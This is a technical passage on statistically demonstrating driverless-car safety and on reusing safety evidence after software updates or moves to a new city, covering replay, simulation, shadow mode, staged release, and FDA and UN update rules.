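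A fleet five times safer than human drivers would cause 0.6 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would still have about a 45 percent chance of causing at least one death and failing this test. After one death, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

### Showing a modest improvement

Developers usually want to claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, which is harder to show when the difference is small. If a fleet causes 20 percent fewer deaths, then in 275 million miles it will average 2.4 deaths where human drivers would average 3. Nobody could tell these rates apart, because chance alone often changes such a count by one or two. With more driving, the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their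 square root. The distance needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement at 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a fatality rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' would take more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the autonomous fleet about 99. The difference of 25 is two and a half times the typical random variation of about 10. A developer who stopped at 5 billion miles would fail to detect the improvement half the time. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

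These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that many injuries and crashes are missing from official statistics, and that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that is safer than human drivers today may therefore not be safer than human drivers a decade later.

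Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to estimate a death rate to within 20 percent. Jones (2025) objected to the fleet size in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, arguing that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but if the larger fleet were only as safe as human drivers, it would kill about 96 people over those miles. A larger fleet produces the evidence sooner by exposing more people to the risk before anyone knows how large it is.

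### The limits of testing very reliable software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already found a similar limit by a Bayesian method, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no view at all and sees t₀ hours of running without failure should expect the software to survive another t hours with probability

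t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer with no prior view of a piece of software's reliability sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, they can give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Regulators commonly require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The software would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before the same observer could give even odds on another billion.

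Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less over time. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

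Confidence in an extremely low failure rate must therefore come mostly from what people believed before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants a median of a million hours to the next failure but will test for only 1,000, and so must believe the million-hour figure almost from the start. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good engineering practice could justify beliefs that strong.

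### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely defend all its details, yet those details can determine the result when a system has had no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask an assessor for the probability θ that a driverless car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and for a lower bound on that rate, which is above zero because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. Many distributions fit both statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

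In their main example, the claim is that the car is as safe as a human driver, with at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The engineering goal is a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets it. As long as nobody dies, the worst case puts that 90 percent exactly at the goal, the highest rate it allows, and the other 10 percent just above p. The 10 percent goes just above p because a far worse car would probably kill someone early in the test, whereas a car that only just fails the claim could drive many millions of miles without a death.

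The assessor's odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds are 9 × e^((p − ε)n), so the distance needed is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues report the same figure, and 476 million miles for an assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence in the goal. The formula also gives the assessor's confidence in the claim at other distances:

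| Miles without a death | Starting confidence 90% | Starting confidence 50% | Starting confidence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 69 million | 95% | 68% | 19% |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 95% | 68% |
| 476 million | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three. A starting confidence of 90 percent therefore replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and it needs similarly strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The record of similar systems could supply more. But even unlimited driving without a death would not support a claim that the death rate is lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor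 has stated no belief about rates below it.

By Zhao and colleagues' method, a single death raises the distance needed for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case then moves the 90 percent from the goal down to the floor, which they set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily as evidence that the car is unsafe. With a floor of one death per 100 billion miles, the distance needed would be about 710 million miles. An assessor who finds the larger figure absurd can reduce it only by giving evidence for a more detailed prior belief.

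Zhao and colleagues also warn that an assumption can be cautious for one purpose but not for another. The worst-case distribution for the average failure rate is not the worst case for confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate, so an assessor who confuses the two will get a result that is too optimistic.

### Adding up miles from different versions

These calculations assume that the car doesn't change while it collects its miles. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo's fleet in 2025, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. The fleet's weekly mileage has since risen. Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week, which is close to the "more than 4 million" that Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over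 220 million miles*. At 3.9 million a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

Waymo changes its software much more often than that. Eleven weeks passed between the release of 20 August 2025, which the company blamed for the school bus violations, and the start of its November update. At the current pace of driving, a version that lasts 11 weeks will cover about 43 million miles. Even if nobody dies in that time, the upper limit on the version's death rate would still be 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate.

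Waymo's total across all versions has now passed 275 million miles, but the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If a fleet did cover 275 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the average death rate of all its versions, weighted by how far each one drove. That limit would apply to the current version only if it were at least as safe as the average, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. Suppose old versions drove 265 million of the miles, and a new version that kills at ten times the human rate drove the last 10 million. The new version would cause an average of 1.1 deaths in that distance, so there is a one in three chance that it would have killed nobody.

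Zhao and colleagues handle this with a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. How far the new version must drive to earn the same confidence depends on φ:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death | Time at 3.9 million miles a week |
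|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

Adding the miles together assumes the case in the first row. In the last row, the new version needs more driving than the old one did because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version met a very strict goal, but is only 80 percent confident that the new one is no worse. At 80 percent, Waymo would probably replace the new version before it had driven the required distance.

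According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no view and sees a method succeed n times out of n should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three harmless updates in a row would therefore justify 80 percent confidence that the next one will be harmless, but 99 percent would take 98 of them. Nobody can confirm that even one update left the death rate unchanged, because no version is driven far enough. Confidence in an update therefore has to come mostly from engineering evidence about what it changed.

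A similar calculation applies when the surroundings change. In a numerical example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) assumes 90 percent confidence that a new operating domain is no more dangerous than the old one. A thousand failure-free scenarios in the old domain then count as much as about 120 in the new one.

### How a low average can hide a dangerous situation

An unchanged car can also be very dangerous in one rare situation and still have an excellent average. In an invented example, flooded streets make up 0.1 percent of a fleet's miles. The cars cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on dry streets and 50 on flooded ones. The average is

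0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles,

less than a quarter of the human rate. Yet a flooded mile is 250 times as dangerous as a dry one.

In 275 million miles, this fleet would drive 275,000 on flooded streets and average 0.14 deaths there. It would have about an 87 percent chance of no deaths in floods, so the developers would probably not learn of the problem from deaths. If the fleet had no deaths anywhere, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for the average rate, but only 1.09 per 100,000 miles for the rate on flooded streets. Showing that the flood rate was below 50 per 100 million miles would take 6 million flooded miles without a death, and therefore 6 billion miles in all, or about 30 years at Waymo's current pace. The developers would do better to test the cars in floods on purpose or keep them off flooded streets.

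The average also depends on where the fleet drives. If the company moved these cars to a city where 2 percent of the miles were flooded, the average would rise, with no change to the software, to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the national rate for human drivers. The school bus violations were a specific failure in a real fleet with a low overall injury rate.

A system may also have many weaknesses, each exposed by a different rare situation. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that events too rare to appear in the test data can together be common. Suppose there are 50 kinds of strange event, each happening once per 100 million miles on average. A developer who collects 100 million miles of data has a 37 percent chance of missing any particular kind, and will miss about 18 of them. Together, those 18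 will occur about once every 5.5 million miles, or roughly every ten days for a fleet the size of Waymo's.

### Using commoner events as proxies

Researchers call commoner events that stand in for a rare harm, such as the leading indicators described earlier, surrogate measures of safety. Kalra and Paddock's figures show how much time they could save:

| Event counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show a 20% improvement | Time at 3.9 million miles a week |
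|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 11 billion | About 55 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 161 million | 41 weeks |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 65 million | 17 weeks |

The shorter times are useful only if the more common event rises and falls with deaths. Waymo's results allow a rough check for minor crashes. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Over 271.3 million miles, those rates give about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 for its cars and 58 for human drivers. That is about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes for human drivers, and one for every 60 for Waymo.

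If Waymo's 182 injury crashes had included serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers' injury crashes, about 10 would have been serious, but only about 3 were. Three crashes are too few for a precise ratio, and Waymo made the comparison itself. But Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar pattern in an earlier period, with 68 percent fewer crashes of all kinds and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In both sets of figures, the improvement in milder crashes understates the improvement in more serious ones.

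The human ratio could just as well make a dangerous car look safe. A car that handles parking and traffic jams perfectly but sometimes fails to detect pedestrians when driving at full speed would have few minor crashes and many deaths. Engineers therefore have to estimate the ratio for their own system.

Hard braking is easy to count because the car logs it automatically, but the count could fall either because the car sees pedestrians sooner or because it misses more of them. Near misses are closer to real crashes than hard braking is. Koopman and Wagner recommend that developers investigate near misses and correct their causes, because if near misses are much more common than losses, developers can gain confidence faster than losses accumulate. They cite aviation as a precedent but give no data on how well near misses predict serious crashes. Developers also have to define a near miss.

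Test drivers' interventions, known as disengagements, are a weaker proxy. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but not for safety claims. The number of disengagements can fall because the software has improved, but also because the drivers have come to trust it or the company has chosen easier routes.

To test a proxy, researchers would compare many versions or cities and check whether a change in the proxy came before a change in serious crashes. Three serious crashes are far too few for this, but researchers could use airbag deployments as an intermediate measure. Alvarez reports that Waymo had 306 fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 67 such crashes in 220 million miles, which may be enough to test whether near misses or hard braking predict airbag deployments. Researchers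 would still have to assume that airbag deployments predict deaths, but this is a weaker assumption than that hard braking predicts deaths.

### Constant conditions, complete reporting and representative exposure

Every calculation in this section assumes that conditions stay constant, so that each mile carries the same risk and one event does not make another more likely. Strigini, in a reply that Jones quotes, concedes that such assumptions are normally false but finds the calculation useful as a best case. A claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full will also fail under realistic conditions, while a claim that passes still needs other support. When miles are linked, for instance because cars repeat the same few routes, each extra mile adds less information than the formula assumes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative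 Bayesian inference to this problem.

The calculations also assume complete reporting. If only a fraction r of events is reported, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(rn), so missing half of the near misses doubles the distance needed. Deaths rarely go uncounted, but minor injuries often do, and more often for human drivers than for Waymo, which has to report its crashes to NHTSA. Waymo therefore applies a 32 percent correction to the human injury figures, and the size of its advantage depends partly on that correction. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, said that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

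A report can also lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed a danger twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many dangers the monitor had missed. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Some errors are hard to classify. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

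Finally, the miles must be representative of the driving that the claim covers. Koopman and Wagner warn against test campaigns made up of "easy" miles. Kalra and Paddock's human death rate includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the surface streets of five urban areas, so 275 million city miles do not match the national figure exactly. Waymo also now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Those miles still provide evidence about pedestrian deaths, but if half of a fleet's 275 million miles were empty, only about 140 million would provide evidence about passenger deaths.

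## Whether old evidence still counts after an update or in a new place

A hypothetical driverless taxi company's cars have covered 50 million miles with version A of its software in a dry city with wide streets. The cars sometimes noticed people late when those people stepped out from behind parked vans, so the engineers retrained the detection network, producing version B. The company now wants to run version B in a rainy city with trams. None of the 50 million miles were driven with version B or in the rainy city.

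The old miles still support a claim about version B in the new city if three premises hold:

| Premise | How engineers test it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The change is confined | Change-impact analysis, regression tests | A feature nobody changed starts to behave differently |
| Its effects are known | Replay, simulation, silent running, staged release | Version B makes choices that nobody has examined |
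| The conditions match | Comparing the two cities situation by situation | Trams, heavy rain or unfamiliar local driving habits |

The better engineers can support these premises, the less further driving the new version needs, as Zhao and colleagues' example showed.

### Tracing an update to the claims it touches

Change-impact analysis means working out what a change could affect and what else has to change with it. The safety standard IEC 61508 requires this analysis when engineers modify something from an earlier phase of development. They must determine which software modules the change affects and which safety activities they have to repeat (*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, 2016). Developers have traditionally done this for safety cases by hand, looking for claims that no longer make sense, no longer match how people will use the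 system, or conflict with new data (*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, 2014).

Software can do part of the search. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that starts from the old system model, the new one and a record of the differences. It also needs the safety case and a set of trace links, which connect parts of the system to the claims and evidence about them. The algorithm follows dependencies through the system model to find how far the change spreads, crosses the trace links into the safety case, and follows the dependencies there. It then labels each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". For version B, the labels might look like this:

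| Element of the safety case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for the detection network | Revise | They describe the old network |
| The car stops in time for pedestrians | Recheck | Stopping depends on detection |
| The car yields correctly to buses | Recheck | The planner uses the same detections |
| The brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second on city streets | Reuse | The brakes do not depend on detection |

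The engineers can also treat the move to the rainy city as a change, because the environment is part of the system model. The claim about the brakes then needs rechecking, since the tests took place on dry roads.

The labels are only as accurate as the trace links. If a link is missing, the algorithm will label a claim "reuse" when it should not. With a link from the prediction software to the yielding features, engineers would have known to recheck those features before the release that Waymo blamed for its school bus violations, though not what they would find. If engineers link everything to everything, they must recheck the whole safety case after every update. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) therefore sets the goal of reusing as much of the old case as is sound, and reports work on more precise links.

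*Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021) outlines how a company could repeat this analysis at every release. Each component gets a small fault tree, a diagram of how failures that enter the component or arise inside it lead to failures in its output. When engineers change the design, a program combines the small trees into a new one for the whole system. It can then generate tests that inject those failures and check that the safety mechanisms respond, and the results go into the safety case automatically. But the pipeline takes its safety requirements from a hazard analysis that people have already done by hand, so if an update creates a new kind of hazard, the pipeline could pass the update without testing for it. Zeller suggests searching for new hazards by simulating the system together with its surroundings and the people in them, which would be much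 more work.

### Regression tests

Regression tests repeat old tests on new software to check that what used to work still works. Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers who retrain a learned component to show that it performs at least as well as before. They also warn that changes in such a component are hard to trace to particular requirements, and suggest more testing to compensate.

To tell whether old test results still hold after an update, engineers need to compare the two versions scene by scene, because a single score can hide new failures. Say version A fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and version B fails 80. B might have fixed 20 scenes and broken none, or fixed 50 and broken 30. In the second case, B is still probably better on average, because if each of the 80 changed results were a coin toss, 50 or more would favour B only about 2 percent of the time. But the engineers need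 to look at all 30 new failures, because one may involve a child on a crossing.

Regression tests also become weaker evidence as they are reused. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 10,000 scenes, they will end up tailoring it to those scenes. They can keep a second set for use only before a release, and replace that set from time to time.

### Why retraining changes behaviour elsewhere

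A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that it uses for many kinds of input, so a change for one kind affects others. When a programmer edits one rule in an ordinary program, by contrast, engineers can often see which functions use it.

For example, suppose a detector gives 0.6 points for visible legs and 0.5 for an upright outline, and reports a pedestrian when the total is at least 1. A person whose legs are hidden behind a van scores 0.5, so the detector misses them. After retraining on such images, the outline is worth 1 point and the detector finds the person. But it now also reports every upright signpost as a pedestrian, including on streets with no parked vans.

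Real networks have millions of weights or more, but the mathematics is similar. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x. A small training step on x moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x), which records how the output depends on each weight. The output for another input x′ then changes by an amount roughly proportional to

∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which nobody can tell by looking at the two scenes. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data, which helps preserve the network's behaviour on those examples and similar ones, but does less for situations in neither set.

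Some robots now use a single network for the whole task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys controllers that turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block" directly into movements. Impact analysis helps little inside such a controller. Retraining can change its only learned component, so nearly every claim about the robot's behaviour needs rechecking.

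A regression suite for such a robot cannot cover every combination of instruction, object and room, but it can cover a fixed list of tasks, each with several starting positions and several wordings of the instruction. It can include every failure that engineers have fixed, and known attacks such as misleading stickers or instructions designed to get round the robot's restrictions. It can also check limits that apply to every task, such as maximum speed and force, and whether the robot stops on command.

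Testing single movements isn't enough either, because errors accumulate over a task, as Li and colleagues point out. If a task takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a robot that gets 99.9 percent of steps right will complete about 61 percent of its tasks, while one that gets 99.8 percent right will complete about 37 percent. Engineers therefore have to test whole tasks, because a drop too small to notice in single steps can ruin many more of them. If a task's success rate falls from 95 to 90 percent, engineers need about 340 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At two minutes a run, that is more than 11 hours per version for one task.

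### Replaying recorded drives

Driverless cars record what their sensors detect, so engineers can feed an old drive to new software and see what it would have done. This method, called log replay, is inexpensive, uses data from real streets and works well for testing detection. If version A detected a pedestrian at 12 metres and version B detects the same pedestrian at 20 metres in the same images, version B did better on that scene.

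The recording stops being valid once version B would have acted differently. Suppose version A braked at 2 metres per second every second and version B would have kept its speed. After t seconds, version B would be t² metres ahead of version A, which is 1 metre after one second and 9 metres after three. The cameras recorded the street from version A's position, so engineers have to reconstruct the view from version B's.

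When a drive recorded with software version A is replayed to test version B, the viewpoint can be corrected to some extent, but the behaviour of other people cannot. If a cyclist pulled out because version A was slowing down, the recorded cyclist will also pull out in front of version B when it isn't slowing, and the replay will show a crash that might never have happened. Replay can also miss a real conflict, which is more dangerous. A driver may have waited at a junction because version A approached without slowing. In the replay, that driver still waits when version B slows down, whereas a real driver might have gone.

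Engineers can set a limit on how far the two versions may diverge before the replay stops counting as evidence. With a limit of half a metre, the replay in the braking example would count for the first 0.7 seconds, and anything after that would need a simulation in which other road users can react. Even a valid replay contains only the situations that version A got into, and version B will meet different ones if it chooses different lanes or waits in different places.

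### Simulation, and how to check the simulator

A simulator calculates what happens after version B acts, so it can continue where a replay has to stop. Engineers can run the software on ordinary computers or on the car's own hardware, and using the car's hardware also reveals delays. But a simulator is a model with assumptions about tyres, cameras and people, so it also needs validation.

To validate the simulator, engineers recreate real drives in it with the same software, speeds and weather, and compare the results. They should use drives that were not used to build or tune the simulator. For braking, they can compare stopping distances. In an invented example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second on a wet road needs 25 metres to stop, but the simulated car needs only 22.5. If version B stops with 2 metres to spare in the simulator under these conditions, it would hit the obstacle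 on the road because it would need 2.5 metres more to stop.

The engineers should therefore report the gap separately for each condition. If the simulator were off by only 0.2 metres on dry roads, and nine in ten of the validation drives were dry, the average gap would be 0.43 metres, which looks harmless but is far below the gap on wet roads. The wet-road gap is the relevant one for the new city.

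Simulated people are harder to check than simulated tyres. Engineers can measure how long a gap real drivers wait for before turning across traffic, or how often pedestrians step back when a car keeps moving, and compare the results with the simulator's. The comparison must cover the spread of results, not just the average, because the few drivers who accept a very short gap cause many of the dangerous moments. Drivers in the rainy city may also behave differently, so a simulator that matches the old city well still needs data from the new one.

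A simulator used to test an update mainly has to predict the difference between the old and new versions accurately. Suppose it underestimates stopping distances on wet roads. If both versions brake at the same point, the error affects them equally, and the comparison may still be fair. If the new version brakes later, it relies more on the simulated grip, and the simulator will make it look better than it is. The risk is greatest if engineers trained the new version in the same simulator, because the training may have rewarded behaviour that works only there.

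### Silent running

Version B can also run on real cars without controlling them, which is called silent running or shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but version A or a human driver controls the steering and brakes. This exposes version B to real, current conditions, and the company can do it in the new city before version B carries anyone there.

Most of the information comes from cases where the two versions disagree. If a fleet drives a million miles a week and the versions disagree significantly once every 2,000 miles, there will be 500 disagreements a week to review. The reviewers should not know which version made which choice, or they may favour the new one. They also need to review some cases where the versions agreed, because both may fail to detect the same object, such as a pane of clean glass.

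Silent running has the same weakness as replay. When the two versions disagree, the car follows version A, so nobody sees how other road users would have responded to version B. Silent running can show that version B would have braked for a tram, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

### Release in stages, with a rule for stopping

The developers eventually have to deploy version B, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend deploying a changed system in a limited capacity first, particularly when it has a learned component whose effects are hard to predict. They add that several versions may then operate at once, so the developers have to check that the versions interact safely. For instance, two taxis that meet in a narrow street might each wait for the other if their rules for giving way differ.

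The company should write down in advance what would make it stop. Otherwise, people who want the release to succeed will have to decide whether the early results are bad enough. In the example below, version A has 2 near misses per 100,000 miles, and the last two thresholds are the ones worked out earlier for missed pedestrians:

| Miles with version B | Near misses expected at version A's rate | Stop at | Chance of stopping needlessly | Chance of catching a worse rate |
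|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% if tripled |
| 500,000 more | 10 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% if doubled |
| 2 million more | 40 | 55 | 1.4% | 76% if half as high again |

The early stages can catch only large increases, but few people are exposed to version B during them. All three stages together would stop a harmless update about 4 percent of the time. The whole release covers only 2.6 million miles, far too few to show whether version B causes more deaths, so the company should also stop the release after certain single events, such as a car driving past a school bus's stop arm.

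The comparison is fair only if both versions drive in the same places at the same times. If the company gives version B to cars that work at midday and leaves version A on the night shift, version B will look better than it is. The company can avoid this by assigning the versions to cars at random.

When a company stops an autonomous system after an update, returning to the previous version is usually safer than writing a hurried fix, because the old evidence applies to that version. The company still has to test the rollback. For example, if the update came with new maps, the previous version may not be able to read them.

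### Moving to another city

To test whether driving conditions in a new city match those in the old one, engineers can divide driving into situations, such as dry days, rainy nights and junctions with trams, and compare how common each is in the two cities. They can then estimate the new city's crash rate by averaging the old city's rates for each situation, weighted by how often the cars will meet that situation in the new city.

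The old miles lose value in the process. If heavy rain made up 1 percent of the miles in the old city and will make up 10 percent in the new one, each rainy mile has to count for about ten. The weighted estimate is then less certain than the raw total suggests. If the share of situation s is p(s) in the old city and q(s) in the new one, and the crash rates are similar, the old miles are worth roughly

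n / Σ (q(s)² / p(s)).

Here, the sum is 0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99 ≈ 1.82, so 50 million miles count as about 27 million. If heavy rain made up 30 percent of the miles in the new city, the same 50 million miles would count as only about 5 million. The old city has no trams, so the formula can't account for them, however many miles the cars drive there. The company would have to test the cars around trams separately or avoid streets with trams.

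The calculation also assumes that a rainy mile is equally dangerous in both cities, which may be false if one has more hills or worse drainage. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* discounts the old evidence further to allow for this.

The company would learn more by changing one thing at a time. If it runs version B in the old city before taking it to the new one, engineers can usually tell whether the software or the place caused a new problem. But good results for version B in the old city and version A in the new one would not prove that version B is safe in the new one. The retrained detector might handle hidden legs well and rain well enough, but fail when rain blurs the outlines it now depends on.

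### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Regulators face the same problem when the maker of an approved product wants to release a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives non-binding advice on plans for such changes to devices that use AI. FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes a policy for medical devices in general.

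A plan has three parts, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. An earlier edition of FDA's guidance recommended that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, each linked to a test with acceptance criteria set in advance. The maker should state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites.

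If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows its own procedure. FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
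| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, judged by a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the last case, the maker planned the change but could not follow its own test procedure. The FDA would treat this as a deviation from the plan, and says such deviations would generally make the device illegal to sell. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use.

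For the patient alarm, the maker has to compare each update with the original device. If each update were instead compared with the previous version and allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent without any of them failing its test. When the comparison is with the original, any update with a sensitivity below 88 percent would fail.

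The margin also determines how much evidence the maker needs. With 500 unstable patients in the test and a measured sensitivity of 90 percent, the lower 95 percent confidence limit is about 87.8 percent, so an update exactly as good as the original would fail. With 1,000 patients, the limit is 88.4 percent, and the update would pass.

The law similarly protects against drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any planned changes can serve as the predicate. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot sell an unsafe device on the promise of a later update.

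Plans are in use, and FDA writes that most of the submissions with plans it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. But FDA's worked examples are invented, so they cannot show how often a plan has stopped a bad update. To find out, researchers would need to know how many updates makers tried, how many of those failed the acceptance criteria, and how many were withdrawn after release. FDA asks makers how they will track adverse events for each update and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version, so some of these records should exist.

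### UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156, a companion to the cybersecurity regulation described earlier, covers software updates for vehicles. The manufacturer must hold a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to document, check and deliver updates. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval, or anything else needed for safe operation. If the update changes something the approval depends on, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. Otherwise, it can install the update under its own procedures.

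| | FDA's change control plans | UN Regulation No. 156 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves in advance | Particular changes and the tests for them | The manufacturer's procedures for updates |
| When an update needs fresh approval | It is a significant change outside the plan, or the maker did not follow the plan | It affects what the vehicle's approval depends on |
| Who sets the standard for performance | The maker proposes it in the plan and FDA reviews it | Other regulations, for the systems they cover |
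| Returning to old software | FDA asks whether the maker has criteria for it | Required after a failed installation, unless the vehicle can reach a safe state |

Under FDA's approach, the regulator knows more about each planned change, but the approach suits changes that the maker can foresee. A company that discovers its cars are passing stopped school buses needs a fix that no plan described. Regulation No. 156 can accommodate such a fix more easily because it doesn't require the manufacturer to list future updates. But its rule about returning to old software applies only when an update fails to install, so it would not cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive worse.

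Under both systems, the manufacturer first classifies each update based on its impact analysis. Suppose version B's engineers recorded no link between the detection network and emergency braking. They could classify the retraining as irrelevant to the approved braking system and install it without asking anyone. An authority that checks only the paperwork would find it complete and miss the error, so it needs to test some updates itself, including ones the manufacturer classified as minor.

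## Whether safety outcomes can be predicted and repeated

A manufacturer that releases an update under its own procedures is in effect predicting that the cars will be at least as safe as before. People can test that prediction only if they know what result would prove it wrong. For example, the manufacturer could predict that the fleet will have between 51 and 92 injury crashes in its next 100 million miles, rather than just saying that the new version is safe.

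A testable safety prediction is a rate with a range, which the developer states before release and someone later checks against the actual rate. The range has to be narrow enough to be useful, since a forecast of 0 to 1,000 crashes would nearly always be right. One correct forecast is weak evidence, so outsiders need to see a series of forecasts, including the wrong ones, to check whether a developer's 95 percent ranges contain the actual rate about 19 times in 20.

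A reproducible outcome is one that recurs when somebody repeats the change or the measurement. That can mean four different things, and a system can pass some of these tests and fail others:

| What should recur | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Give one version the same input many times | The car brakes in some runs and not in others |
| Rate in a later period | Count crashes per mile again with the same version | The rate changes by more than chance allows |
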